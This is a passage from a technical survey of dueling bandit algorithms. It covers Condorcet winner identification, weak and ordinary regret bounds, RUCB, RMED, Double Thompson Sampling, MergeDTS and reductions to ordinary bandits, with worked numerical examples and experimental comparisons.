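Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, reduce the number of duels needed for the search by accounting for how many heavy losses each option has. Suppose s opponents beat an option by a gap of at least h. The learner has to try about K/s opponents to find one of them, at about 1/h² duels each, so the search takes about K/(s·h²) duels. Confirming the loss with high confidence then takes another log(1/δ)/h² duels. Heavy losses are therefore easier to confirm than light ones, but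 they can be harder to find if they are rare. The algorithm finds the best balance for each option without knowing s or h in advance.

To see how much this can save, take 100 options whose winner has a gap of only 0.01 over each of the others. The other 99 form cycles in which each loses to 49 of the rest with a gap of 0.3. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the three approaches need roughly:

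| Approach | Search | Confirmation, times log(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the winner beats everyone | none | 990,000 |
| Karnin's search for heavy losses | at least 111,000 | 1,100 |
| Search that uses the number of heavy losses | 2,200 | 1,100 |

These figures show how the bounds scale, not how many duels a real run would take. The new bound omits several logarithmic factors, including a logarithm raised to the sixth power, and these could cancel much of the advantage at this size.

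Saad and colleagues prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Starting from any preference matrix without ties, they construct another with the same winner and the same search and confirmation costs, but with the informative entries where the learner can't predict them. On that matrix, any algorithm with error probability at most δ has at least a δ chance of needing as many duels as the bound, up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns unusually long runs. The average can be much lower, and when δ is very small, Karnin's bound on it can be smaller by a factor of up to K. An operator who needs a near-certain limit on the number of duels will therefore probably need to allow for many more than the average.

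In simulations with 64 options, the new algorithm needed fewer duels than Maiti and co-authors' method, but Karnin's approach was sometimes competitive. As the number of options rose from 100 to 900, the number of duels Karnin's approach needed grew much faster. Saad and colleagues replaced the conservative constants from the theory with a fixed multiplier for each method, so these results are better evidence for the predicted growth than for any particular number of duels.

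### Why total weak regret can stay bounded

*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) introduces Winner Stays, an algorithm that keeps weak regret low by holding on to a winning option and testing the others against it. The paper uses a binary version of weak regret, in which a round adds 1 if the best option is not in the duel and 0 if it is.

Each option's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses, so every score starts at 0. The learner always duels the two options with the highest scores and breaks ties in favour of those it has just shown. The winner of the first duel moves up to 1 and faces a new opponent, whose score is still 0. These two duel until one reaches 2 and the other falls to −1, and the winner then faces the next opponent. After one pass through all the options, the final winner has a score of K − 1 and every other option has −1. The learner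 then starts another pass with this winner as the incumbent.

The incumbent gets harder to replace with every pass because its lead grows. Suppose A is the incumbent at the start of the second pass in the running example, with a score of 3, and B is its first challenger, with a score of −1. B takes over only if it gets five wins ahead in their match before A gets one win ahead. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching a target or going broke. Since A wins each duel with probability 0.6, B succeeds about 4.8 percent of the time. If the same match opens the third pass, B needs to get nine wins ahead, and its chance falls to 0.9 percent. In the fourth pass, its chance is 0.2 percent.

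The probability that the best option loses its place therefore falls geometrically from pass to pass. A wrong incumbent also builds up a lead, so it takes longer to remove in later passes. But the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of passes, while the probability of having a wrong incumbent shrinks geometrically, so the total expected weak regret over infinitely many passes is finite. Ordinary regret cannot stay bounded, because the lower bound of order log T still applies.

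Chen and Frazier prove that total expected weak regret is of order K² if there is a Condorcet winner and K log K if there is a total order. Neither bound depends on T, but both depend strongly on the smallest gap between any two options. The bound for a total order grows with the inverse sixth power of that gap. In the running example, where B and C have a gap of 0.07, this bound is about 419,000, which is too large to be useful for a run of 10,000 rounds.

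The algorithm does much better than this bound in practice. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option won each duel with probability 0.8, Winner Stays found the best one after about 500 duels and its weak regret stopped growing. Chen and Frazier also adapt the algorithm to ordinary regret by having the incumbent duel itself after each pass, for exponentially more rounds each time. The regret then grows as K log T, but the rate at which the number of rounds grows has to stay below a limit that depends on the smallest gap, which the learner usually doesn't know.

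### One routine for three goals

Identification, weak regret and ordinary regret all require finding the same option and differ only in what the learner should do afterwards. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, from June 2026, uses one identification routine for all three. It assumes that there is a Condorcet winner and that no two options are tied, but the other options may form cycles. Here Δ is the smallest gap between any two options, whether or not one of them is the winner.

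The routine starts with any option as the champion and divides the rest into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to half of all the options. Starting with the smallest block, it holds a knockout tournament within each one, and the block's winner then duels the champion for the title. The Condorcet winner either starts as champion or belongs to exactly one block. If every match involving it gives the right result, it wins its block, becomes champion and stays champion. The results of other matches don't matter, so mistakes and cycles among the other options do no harm. The routine also allows larger blocks a higher error probability, which keeps the expected number of duels proportional to K.

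Once the learner has identified the best option, what it does next depends on its goal. The two regret bounds use binary regret, which for ordinary regret means that a round adds 1 unless the best option duels itself.

| Goal | What the learner does next | Order of the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | stops and names the champion | (K/Δ²)(log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)) duels |
| Weak regret | keeps testing the champion against all the others | (K/Δ²) log(1/Δ) |
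| Ordinary regret, T known | duels the champion against itself | (K/Δ²)(log T + log(1/Δ)) |

For weak regret, the learner tests the champion against every other option, then holds a tournament between the champion and any options that seem to beat it. It repeats this process, dividing the error probability by four each time, so the total stays bounded. This improves on the K² bound for Winner Stays under the same kind of preferences. A 2024 algorithm by Saad et al. had already achieved weak regret proportional to K by a different method, with a bound that depends only on the winner's gaps.

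The experiments use simulated preference matrices in which the winner beats everyone and the other options form cycles. With 256 options, a winner's gap of 0.32 and δ = 0.1, every method named the right option in all 100 runs. The average number of duels was:

| Method | Duels | Gap information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Falahatgar and colleagues' knockout | 8,360 | tolerance based on the winner's gap |
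| Plain knockout | 10,650 | none |
| Tree-guided routine | 12,730 | none |
| Winner Stays with added identification | 25,070 | none |
| Sequential elimination | 47,180 | tolerance based on the winner's gap |

The plain knockout, which holds one tournament among all the options, needed fewer duels than the tree-guided routine at every size tested. The paper's analysis also gives both methods bounds of the same order. The results therefore support the plan of identifying first and exploiting afterwards, but they don't show that dividing the options into blocks is an improvement.

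For weak regret over 50,000 rounds, the tree-guided method averaged about 10,000, compared with 20,600 for Winner Stays, and its results varied much less between runs. The version of Winner Stays with added identification had a lower average, 5,500, but was less consistent. For ordinary regret over 100,000 rounds, the tree-guided method averaged 22,000 when it knew T, the lowest of all the algorithms tested. When it didn't know T, it had to repeat the identification at increasing confidence levels, and its regret rose to 62,800, higher than the 56,400 for Winner Stays.

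The method's main weakness, which Yue and colleagues also found in knockout tournaments, is that the learner can spend a very long time separating two inferior options. With the winner's gap fixed at 0.30 and the gaps among the others reduced to 0.05, identifying the winner took an average of 1.1 million duels. In the corresponding regret experiments, the learner had not finished identifying the winner after a million rounds in any of 100 runs. If the learner knows a lower bound on the winner's gap, it can cap the length of every match, since a match that runs past the cap probably doesn't involve the winner. With the exact gap supplied, identification took about 9,500 duels. Learning such a bound during the run while keeping the guarantees is still an open problem.

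## Choosing the next duel by confidence bounds, divergence or sampling

Most of the algorithms in the previous section eliminate options permanently, and several need to know T in advance to decide how much evidence an elimination requires. T is often hard to guess, and the learner explores for too long if the operator sets it too high, or runs out of time before finding the best option if it is too low. Zoghi and colleagues point out that restarting with longer and longer horizons avoids the guess but turns a log T bound into one of order (log T)².

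Relative Upper Confidence Bound, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence and Double Thompson Sampling choose every duel from the full record so far, without separate phases for exploring and exploiting. An option that looks bad now can return later. In their standard forms, none of them requires T in advance, and they assume little more than that a Condorcet winner exists. All three store a K × K table of how often each option has beaten each of the others, but they differ in how they use it to choose the next duel.

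### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) applies the upper confidence bounds of the ordinary bandit to the preference matrix. In round t, the learner computes an optimistic value for every pair:

U(i,j) = W(i,j)/N(i,j) + √(α log t / N(i,j))

Here W(i,j) is the number of times i has beaten j, N(i,j) is the number of duels between them, and α controls how much the learner explores. Pairs that have not yet dueled get a U above one half in both directions, and U(i,i) is always exactly one half. If U(i,j) and U(j,i) are both above one half, the results don't yet show which option is better.

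An option is a possible winner if its optimistic value is at least one half against every other option. The learner picks the first option of the duel from the possible winners. It then picks as the opponent the option j with the highest U(j, first), the one most likely to show that the first option is not the true winner. The learner duels the first option against itself only if no other option has an optimistic value of one half or more against it.

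In round 1 of the running example, no pair has been compared, so all four options are possible winners. Suppose the learner picks C, breaks the tie among opponents in favour of D, and C wins. With α = 0.51, the setting in most experiments, D's value against C in round 2 is 0 + √(0.51 × log 2) = 0.59, so D is still a possible winner. If the learner picks C again, it will choose A or B as the opponent, because options untested against C have higher values than D.

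Now suppose the learner has run 600 duels and every pair's win rate matches its true probability. A has dueled B 300 times, C 120 times and D 56 times, and the remaining 124 duels were among B, C and D. The optimistic values, with the row option against the column option, are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.704 | 0.832 | 0.991 |
| B | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.799 | 0.968 |
| C | 0.498 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.961 |
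| D | 0.491 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.500 |

C and D have values below one half against A, so only A and B are possible winners. If the learner picks A, the highest value in A's column is B's 0.504. If it picks B, the highest value in B's column is A's 0.704. Either way, the next duel is A against B. If A keeps winning 60 percent of these duels, B's value against A drops below one half after about 30 more. A is then the only possible winner and has the highest value in its own column, so it duels itself.

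The log t term keeps the learner from settling permanently on A. While A duels itself, the other records stay the same but t grows, so B's value slowly rises until it reaches one half again and B duels A once more. At a gap of 0.10, the learner needs about 51 × log t duels between A and B by round t. This means a new duel between them about every 12 rounds at round 630 and about every 200 rounds by round 10,000.

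### Why the number of pairs need not multiply log T

In the 2013 version of RUCB, the learner picks uniformly among the possible winners. Zoghi and colleagues proved that each pair needs at most order log T duels, but with about K²/2 pairs, this only gave a regret bound of order K² log T.

The version published in 2014 adds a favourite. Whenever only one possible winner remains, it becomes the favourite and stays the favourite until it is no longer a possible winner. If other options become possible winners again, the learner picks the favourite half the time and one of the others the rest of the time.

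The proof of the better bound starts from a round after which every true probability lies inside its confidence interval. Once the best option duels itself after that round, it must be the only possible winner, so it becomes the favourite. It stays the favourite because its true winning probabilities are all above one half and its optimistic values are at least as high. From then on, whenever some rival is still in doubt, the learner has at least an even chance of starting from the best option. The best option duels its K − 1 rivals at most order K log T times in total, and the learner runs only about as many other duels in between. Pairs that don't include the best option matter mainly before it becomes the favourite, and their contribution to the regret doesn't grow with T. *MergeDTS* summarises the resulting regret bound as K² + K log T.

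For large T, the regret grows like that of an ordinary bandit with K options, without any assumption about transitivity. Zoghi and colleagues found this surprising because the preference matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries.

The guarantee is not useful for the settings that work best in practice. It holds with high probability for α above 1/2 and on average for α above 1, but the round at which the intervals become reliable depends heavily on α. For four options and a 10 percent chance of failure, the formula gives round 480 at α = 1 and roughly round 10^196 at α = 0.51. The experiments with α = 0.51 are therefore evidence of how the algorithm behaves, but they are too short for the theorem to be useful.

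### The lowest achievable regret

RUCB's bound has the right order in T, but this leaves open how large the constant in front of log T has to be. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues worked out the answer for every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. They measure the evidence from a duel by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true winning probability p and one half:

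d(p, 1/2) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))

This is the average evidence each duel gives that the two options are not equally good. It is zero at p = 1/2, and about twice the squared gap between p and 1/2 when that gap is small.

To rule out an inferior option i, the learner needs about log T units of evidence from duels that i tends to lose. With less, it can't exclude a similar matrix in which i narrowly beats every option that really beats it, as in the worst-case argument for the Interleaved Filter. If the learner gathers only half of log T, there is a probability of about 1/√T that the results look as though they came from this other matrix. A learner that does well on the other matrix would then duel i against itself in almost every round. On the true matrix, this mistake adds regret of order T when it happens, and so about √T on average, which eventually exceeds any multiple of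 log T.

The learner can choose which opponents supply the evidence. A duel between i and j adds half the sum of their two gaps to the regret and yields d(P(i,j), 1/2) units of evidence, so dividing the first by the second gives the regret per unit. The learner does best to get all the evidence from the opponent with the lowest ratio, since any mixture of opponents costs at least as much. Adding up the inferior options gives the lower bound, where the best option is option 1 and gap(1,i) is its advantage over i:

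lim inf R(T)/log T ≥ Σ over i ≠ 1 of min over j that beat i of [gap(1,i) + gap(1,j)] / [2 d(P(i,j), 1/2)]

R(T) is the expected regret, and the limit is as T goes to infinity. The bound applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. Without this condition, a learner could duel A against itself in every round and have no regret whenever A is the best option.

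In the running example, the regret from ruling out each option, as a multiple of log T, is:

| Option to rule out | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.5 | | |
| C | 1.5 | 13.0 | |
| D | 0.96 | 3.1 | 10.3 |

Ruling out D adds the least regret when its opponent is A. A duel between D and A adds 0.125 to the regret, compared with 0.175 for a duel between D and B, and gives more than twice as much evidence because A beats D more often than B does. A is also the best opponent for ruling out B and C, so the lower bound on regret is about 4.9 log T. At T = 10,000, this is 45, compared with about 213 for the Interleaved Filter with pruning. This comparison is rough because the lower bound applies in the limit of very long runs. The bound that Zoghi and colleagues proved for RUCB is much larger, with a log T coefficient of about 175 at α = 0.51, compared with 4.9 in the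 lower bound.

Dueling an inferior option against another inferior option can rule it out with less regret than dueling it against the best one. Suppose option 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2 with probability 0.9. A duel between two of the inferior options adds twice as much regret as a duel with option 1, but yields about 18 times as much evidence. Ruling out each inferior option against its strongest opponent instead of option 1 reduces the total regret from 7.4 log T to 0.8 log T. Saad and colleagues use the same advantage of heavy losses for identification.

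Such cases require one of the weaker options to beat another by a wide margin. If the best option beats two others with probability 0.7 each, one of those two has to beat the other about 78 percent of the time before comparing them rules out the loser with less regret than comparing the loser with the best option. In the data from the preprint archive's search engine, the best of the six retrieval functions was the opponent that ruled out each of the others with the least regret, even though the second-best beat the fourth by a larger margin than the best did. For a set of 16 Microsoft rankers, the best ranker was occasionally not the lowest-regret opponent, but using it anyway raised the regret by less than 1.2 percent on average.

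### Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence

Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED) estimates the evidence against each option and stops testing an option once that evidence reaches about log t. To compute this evidence, I(i), for option i, the learner takes each opponent against which i has won at most half of its duels, multiplies the number of duels between them by d(i's win rate against that opponent, 1/2), and adds up the results. Then e^(−I(i)) is a rough likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. An option that is ahead of every opponent has I(i) = 0.

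The basic version, RMED1, starts by dueling every pair once. After that, an option is a candidate if its score is within log t + f(K) of the lowest score, where f(K) depends only on the number of options. The learner uses each candidate in turn as the first option in a duel. The opponent is usually the option with the lowest score, which is the most likely winner so far. But if the candidate has a winning record against that option and a losing record against some other, the learner picks the opponent against which the candidate has done worst.

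After the same 600 duels in the running example, the scores are 0 for A, 6.0 for B, 7.4 for C and 9.9 for D. In their experiments, Komiyama and colleagues set f(K) to 0.3 × K^1.01, which puts the cutoff at 7.6, so A, B and C are candidates and D is not. B and C duel A when their turns come. A duels itself, because it has the lowest score and no losing record. C, which RUCB had already excluded, is still a candidate here only because of the allowance f(K). Without that allowance, the cutoff would be 6.4, and only A and B would remain.

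RMED also adds up evidence across opponents, whereas RUCB considers each opponent separately. D's score of 9.9 includes 7.3 from its duels with A, 2.0 from those with B and 0.5 from those with C. RUCB keeps D as a possible winner until a single opponent is clearly better than D, even if D narrowly loses to many others.

RMED1 settles on the best option once that option is ahead of all the others, since its score is then zero and the other scores rise above the cutoff. The cutoff grows with log t, so the learner keeps returning to each inferior option just often enough to maintain the required evidence. As T grows, the regret approaches the amount incurred by ruling out each inferior option through duels with the best one. This amount equals the lower bound in the running example but is about nine times the bound in the four-option cycle.

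RMED2 removes this weakness by using the results so far to estimate which opponent can rule out each option with the least regret. This estimate requires some information about every pair, so the learner duels each pair at least α log log t times by round t, where α is a separate setting from the one in RUCB. The double logarithm grows so slowly that these duels don't affect the limit. With α = 3, each pair needs only 9 duels by round 10 million, although for 64 options this still adds up to about 18,000 duels. The learner also occasionally tests each candidate against the most likely winner, in case its estimate of the best opponent is wrong.

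Komiyama and colleagues believe that RMED2 reaches the lower bound but did not prove it. Their proof covers a simpler version that needs to know T, does all its extra exploration at the start, and then fixes, for the rest of the run, its choice of the opponent that rules out each arm with the least regret. This simpler version was the first dueling bandit algorithm whose regret was proven to match the lower bound, including the constant.

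The lower bound leaves out regret that doesn't grow with T, which can be large for RMED. RMED's regret bound includes a term of order K × e^(AK − f(K)), where A depends on the preference matrix, so f(K) has to grow faster than K to control it. In tests on the Microsoft data at T = 10 million, with f(K) set to zero, regret was 100 times as high with 128 options as with 16. A small positive f(K) removed most of this increase. The choice of f(K) matters far more than the constant in front of log T, but an operator who knows only that RMED is "optimal" could easily overlook it.

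### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu proposed a randomised alternative in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*. For each pair, the learner keeps a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of P(i,j) is given the record between i and j. The distribution is flat before the first duel and narrows around the win rate as the duels accumulate. Each round has four steps:

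1. Compute RUCB's optimistic values and count how many opponents each option could beat. Keep only the options with the highest count.
2. Draw a value of P(i,j) for every pair. Among the options kept, the one that beats the most opponents according to these draws becomes the first option.
3. Draw new values for how likely each other option is to beat the first one, and set the first option's value against itself to one half.
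4. Leave out any option that already clearly beats the first one, and pick the option with the highest value as the opponent.

When A is the first option, it duels itself if the new draws for B, C and D against A are all below one half. This becomes more likely as the distributions narrow. With the earlier record of 600 duels, the draw for B would exceed one half about once in 3,700 rounds. Double Thompson Sampling would therefore almost always duel A against itself at this point, while RUCB would duel A against B.

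The second draw has to be independent of the first. If the learner reused the same values, an option that beat every opponent in the first draw would always duel itself, which produces no information. Early in the run, this would often happen to an inferior option. A new draw gives the other options another chance to look better than the first option. Independence also helps the analysis, because once the first option is fixed, picking its opponent resembles an ordinary bandit problem in which each option's reward is its chance of beating the first.

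Relative Confidence Sampling, an earlier combination of RUCB and Thompson sampling, used random draws only to choose the first option, which had to beat all the others in the draw. If no option did, the learner picked one at random. Wu and Liu attribute much of their improvement to counting how many opponents each option beats instead, since the learner can then pick the best option even when it narrowly loses to one opponent in the draw.

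They keep the confidence bounds because this count can favour the wrong option for a long time. In the T-shirt example from Jamieson and colleagues, the Condorcet winner beats only about half of its opponents in a typical early draw, while the Borda winner beats nearly all of its own, so the learner would keep choosing the Borda winner as the first option of the duel. The bounds rule out the Borda winner once the learner has dueled it against the Condorcet winner often enough to see that it loses. The filter in step 4 matters mainly when there is no Condorcet winner, which a later section covers.

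Wu and Liu also tested a version without either filter. It had higher regret on a five-option matrix of the kind just described, but lower regret on two five-option sets of Microsoft rankers. In most practical settings, the first filter rarely removed anything. It mainly protects against unusual matrices, and the proofs depend on it.

The regret bound is of order K² log T in general and K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. Both bounds require that no two options are tied, and the second also requires that each inferior option has a single strongest opponent. The double logarithm comes from applying a logarithmic bound twice. An inferior option is chosen as the first option in only about K log T rounds. Within those rounds, the learner faces something like an ordinary bandit problem, so each opponent other than the strongest appears only about log(K log T) times.

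With many options, the K² log log T term dominates. Ignoring constants, it is about 11 times as large as K log T for 64 options and 10 million rounds. *MergeDTS* suggests that the bound is loose, because the algorithm has a weaker guarantee than RUCB but lower regret in experiments.

### Comparisons on simulated duels

The published experiments draw the winner of each duel from a fixed preference matrix, usually estimated from search data. Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with Beat-the-Mean and with SAVAGE, an algorithm that duels random pairs and removes options that clearly lose, on sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, with 100 runs of up to 4.5 million rounds. RUCB's average regret was less than half that of SAVAGE on all three sets, and its worst run had considerably less regret than SAVAGE's best. The regret of Beat-the-Mean was still growing in proportion to T at the end of the runs.

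Komiyama and colleagues then compared RMED with RUCB and five other algorithms:

| Data | Options | Runs | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval functions from the preprint archive | 6 | 1,000 | RMED1 |
| Artificial cycle described above | 4 | 1,000 | RMED2 |
| Artificial order with evenly spaced gaps | 8 | 1,000 | RMED1 |
| Preferences of 5,000 people in Japan for types of sushi | 16 | 1,000 | RMED1 |
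| Microsoft rankers | 16 and 64 | 100 | RMED1 |

RMED1 had less than half of RUCB's regret on every dataset except the artificial cycle. It also beat RMED2 on all the realistic data, where the best option is nearly always the opponent that leads to the least regret, so looking for another gains little. The 2013 and 2014 versions of RUCB performed similarly, so the favourite seems to matter more for the proof than for the results. The experiments excluded random sets of Microsoft rankers that had no Condorcet winner.

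In Wu and Liu's experiments, Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than both RUCB and RMED1 on sets of up to 32 Microsoft rankers, the sushi data and the six retrieval functions. Its regret eventually grew at about the same rate as RMED1's, but reached that rate sooner. RMED chooses directly from its estimates, so it can spend a long time on inferior options if the first few results are misleading. Double Thompson Sampling recovers faster because its random draws always give the best option some chance of being picked. The asymptotic lower bound doesn't account for the regret saved this way.

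Their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they use Copeland regret instead of the average gap. They say that the choice of regret measure made little difference to the ranking of the algorithms, except on one artificial matrix with five options. In this matrix, the best option beats each of the others with probability 0.55, and the second beats each of the remaining three with probability 0.95. SAVAGE had the lowest Copeland regret on it. Dueling random pairs may work well here because, by the lower-bound formula, ruling out each of the last three options against the second option adds about 50 times less regret than ruling it out against the best one, even when regret is measured by average gaps.

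Each of these papers found its own algorithm the best overall, and the results depend on the settings. The evidence for Double Thompson Sampling is still fairly strong for small collections, because *MergeDTS*, which proposes a competing algorithm, also calls it the best existing method at that scale.

### Late results and large collections

All of these algorithms update their records after every duel, but a search engine may process clicks only once an hour. In an experiment lasting a million rounds, Wu and Liu delivered the results in batches and compared their algorithm with a version of RMED for Copeland winners, introduced in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016). As the batches grew, the regret of the RMED version rose much faster than that of Wu and Liu's algorithm. Between updates, a deterministic rule tends to repeat the same choices, while random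 draws continue to vary them.

The algorithm in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) instead chooses duels in batches, fixing every duel in a batch before seeing any of the results. It first tries to identify the Condorcet winner in a few batches, then uses that winner to eliminate the other options. With about log T batches, its regret grows logarithmically in T, which is the best possible order, so the learner doesn't need to update after every duel.

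A large number of options causes more trouble than late results do. Double Thompson Sampling draws a value for every pair in every round, so with 700 options it makes about 245,000 draws to choose one duel. The K² terms in the regret bounds also become significant. *MergeDTS* addresses both problems by dividing the options into small batches and comparing only options in the same batch. It removes an option as soon as its optimistic value against some other option in the batch is below one half. When half of the options are gone, it merges the batches and continues.

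Within a batch, MergeDTS uses random draws to pick a strong first option, then a second set of draws to pick the opponent that looks weakest against it, which is the opposite of how RUCB picks an opponent. The best option in a batch is probably not the best overall, so there is no point in confirming that it leads the batch. Choosing a weak opponent lets the learner remove that opponent soon, and avoids long matches between options that are almost equally good.

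The regret bound is of order K log T divided by the square of the smallest gap between any two distinguishable options. It has no K² term, but the smallest gap may be between two poor options, and the learner needs to know T. The analysis also assumes that at most a third of the options are uninformative. This assumption comes from a Yahoo dataset in which 181 of the 700 rankers return documents in random order, so no number of duels could tell them apart.

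In tests with 136, 220 and 700 rankers, MergeDTS had lower regret than the other algorithms in most settings. MergeRUCB, an earlier algorithm that uses the same batches but picks the first option uniformly at random, had almost twice the regret. These results required tuning the parameters, some to values outside the range the theory allows.

Researchers still use these algorithms as baselines. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) compares MergeDTS with Double Thompson Sampling and RMED1, among others, but omits RUCB because other baselines had already outperformed it. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) still uses RUCB as a baseline for choosing among language models, but measures how soon it settles on a model that meets given limits such as price and speed, which is weak evidence about its regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* treats RMED as the theoretical reference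 point for problems with no structure beyond a Condorcet winner. When options come with descriptive features, researchers usually compare against other methods. For example, *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) uses four baselines designed for such features and none of the three algorithms described here.

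## Reducing duels to ordinary bandit problems

RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling borrow ideas from ordinary bandit algorithms, but each needed its own rules for choosing pairs and its own proof. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) looks for ways to run an ordinary bandit algorithm unchanged, counting a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as a reward of 0. Most ordinary algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays fixed, but in a duel an option's chance of winning depends on its opponent. A weak option can have a better record than a strong one if it faces weaker opponents.

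### Utilities with a linear link

Ailon and colleagues assume that every option i has a hidden utility u(i) between 0 and 1, and that winning probabilities are linear in the difference between utilities:

P(i,j) = (1 + u(i) − u(j))/2

The gap between two options is then half the difference between their utilities. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The average reward for choosing each one is:

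| Opponent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Replacing opponent A with opponent D raises every reward by 0.25 and leaves the differences between options unchanged. A is the best choice against any opponent, including a randomly drawn one, and its lead over B is always 0.10. In the Bradley–Terry example used so far, the differences are only roughly constant. For example, A's lead over B is 0.10 when the opponent is A, but 0.08 when it is D.

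The linear link is a strong assumption because gaps have to add up exactly. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, A would have to beat C with probability 1.1, so no set of utilities fits these preferences.

A reduction in the other direction shows that duels can't be easier than ordinary bandit problems. A learner with an ordinary bandit problem can play two options, use their rewards to simulate a duel, and pass the result to a dueling algorithm. Ailon and colleagues note that this at most doubles the regret, so the lower bounds for ordinary bandits also apply to duels, up to a constant factor.

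### Doubler

Doubler divides the run into phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, and keeps the opponent's strategy fixed within each phase. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks the right-hand option in each duel and receives a reward of 1 if that option wins. The left-hand option is the opponent, drawn at random from the options that the algorithm picked in the previous phase. Doubler resets the algorithm's memory at the start of each phase.

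Suppose the algorithm picked A in 60 percent of the rounds of one phase, B in 30 percent and D in 10 percent. In the next phase, the left-hand option has an average utility of 0.69, so choosing A on the right earns an average reward of (1 + 0.8 − 0.69)/2 = 0.555, and choosing B earns 0.455. These averages stay the same for the whole phase, so choosing the right-hand option is an ordinary bandit problem with A as the best option.

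The right-hand side therefore has the same regret as the ordinary algorithm. The left-hand side has the same average regret per round as the right had in the previous phase, but the new phase is twice as long, so the total is twice as large. When both sides are added, each phase's right-hand regret counts about three times. If the ordinary algorithm has logarithmic regret, summing over about log T phases gives a bound of order (log T)². The extra factor of log T is about 14 at a million rounds. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows like √T instead, the last few phases account for most of the sum, and Doubler adds only a constant factor.

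### MultiSBM

MultiSBM avoids the additional logarithm by running K bandit algorithms, one for each option. "SBM" stands for singleton bandit machine, an ordinary bandit algorithm used as a component. The right-hand option from one round becomes the left-hand option in the next, and the algorithm assigned to that option picks its opponent. For example, if C is on the left, C's algorithm might pick A. In the next round, A is on the left and A's algorithm picks the opponent.

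C's algorithm only receives results from duels against C, so each option's average reward stays the same. This is true for any fixed preference matrix, with or without a linear link.

Ailon and colleagues prove a much better bound on the total regret than the obvious one, which is K times the regret of a single algorithm. An inferior option's algorithm runs only after some algorithm has picked that option, which happens on the order of log T times. Its regret is logarithmic in that number of rounds, so it grows like log log T. The best option's algorithm handles almost all the other rounds. As it learns to pick the best option, that option appears on the left more often, which gives the algorithm more data. The proof requires an ordinary bandit algorithm that is unlikely to pick an inferior option far more often than expected. Upper confidence bounds with slightly wider intervals meet this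 condition.

For large T, the regret has the same order as that of a single ordinary algorithm, the sum of log T/gap over the inferior options. However, T may have to be extremely large, because the full bound multiplies the sum of 1/gap by (log T + K log K + K log log T + a term that depends on the gaps). With four options and 10,000 rounds, log T is 9.2 and the next two terms add up to 14.4. With 100 options, those two terms add up to about 683, so in any realistic run the guarantee is much weaker than the leading term alone would give.

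### Sparring

Sparring is the simplest of the three methods. One bandit algorithm picks the left option and another picks the right option. The algorithm whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0.

Here the rewards are not stationary, because each algorithm's opponent is also learning. In the example with linear utilities, A wins 75 percent of its duels while its opponent keeps picking D, but only 50 percent once the opponent has learned to pick A. An algorithm that tried C early, against D, and A late, against A, would record a win rate of 60 percent for C and 50 percent for A. Confidence intervals don't account for this, since they are calculated as if old and new results for an option had the same average.

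Ailon and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for Sparring with fixed preferences. They conjectured that its regret is about equal to the combined regret of its two algorithms, but also thought the two might get stuck together on inferior options. For utilities that change arbitrarily, they stated without proof that Sparring matches the regret of its two algorithms, up to a constant, if both are designed for changing rewards.

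In experiments by Ailon and colleagues, Sparring had lower regret than Doubler, MultiSBM, Interleaved Filter and Beat-the-Mean in all 16 settings. Fifteen settings combined five patterns of utilities for six options with three link functions, two of them nonlinear. The other used the preferences measured on the scientific archive's search engine. The researchers averaged the results over 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds.

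Later work explained part of this success. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, analysed Self-Sparring, a variant in which a single Thompson sampling algorithm supplies both options. They assume that preferences are close enough to linear that, if one option is better than another, its chance of beating any weaker third option is higher by at least a fixed fraction of its advantage in a direct duel between the two. Under this assumption, the algorithm converges to the best option, and its regret eventually grows as K log T divided by the gap between the best two options. The result is asymptotic, so it does not bound the regret of a run of a given length.

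Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, gave the first logarithmic bound for Sparring. Under a linear link, the other side's choices shift all rewards equally, so the differences between them stay fixed. Their new bandit algorithm has logarithmic regret under these conditions, so Sparring with two copies of it has regret of order Σ log T/gap. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling have no such guarantee. The regret of both grew almost linearly in T in an experiment where the common level of the rewards shifted over time. The experiment shows why the usual proofs can't be applied, but it doesn't show that Sparring fails with these algorithms, because Zimmert and Seldin deliberately designed the shifts to be difficult.

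### When preferences change over time

Users' preferences may change with the season or the time of day. In the adversarial version of the problem, every round has its own preference matrix, and the sequence of matrices can be anything. Algorithms such as RUCB, which pool all the results for a pair, then have no fixed probability to estimate.

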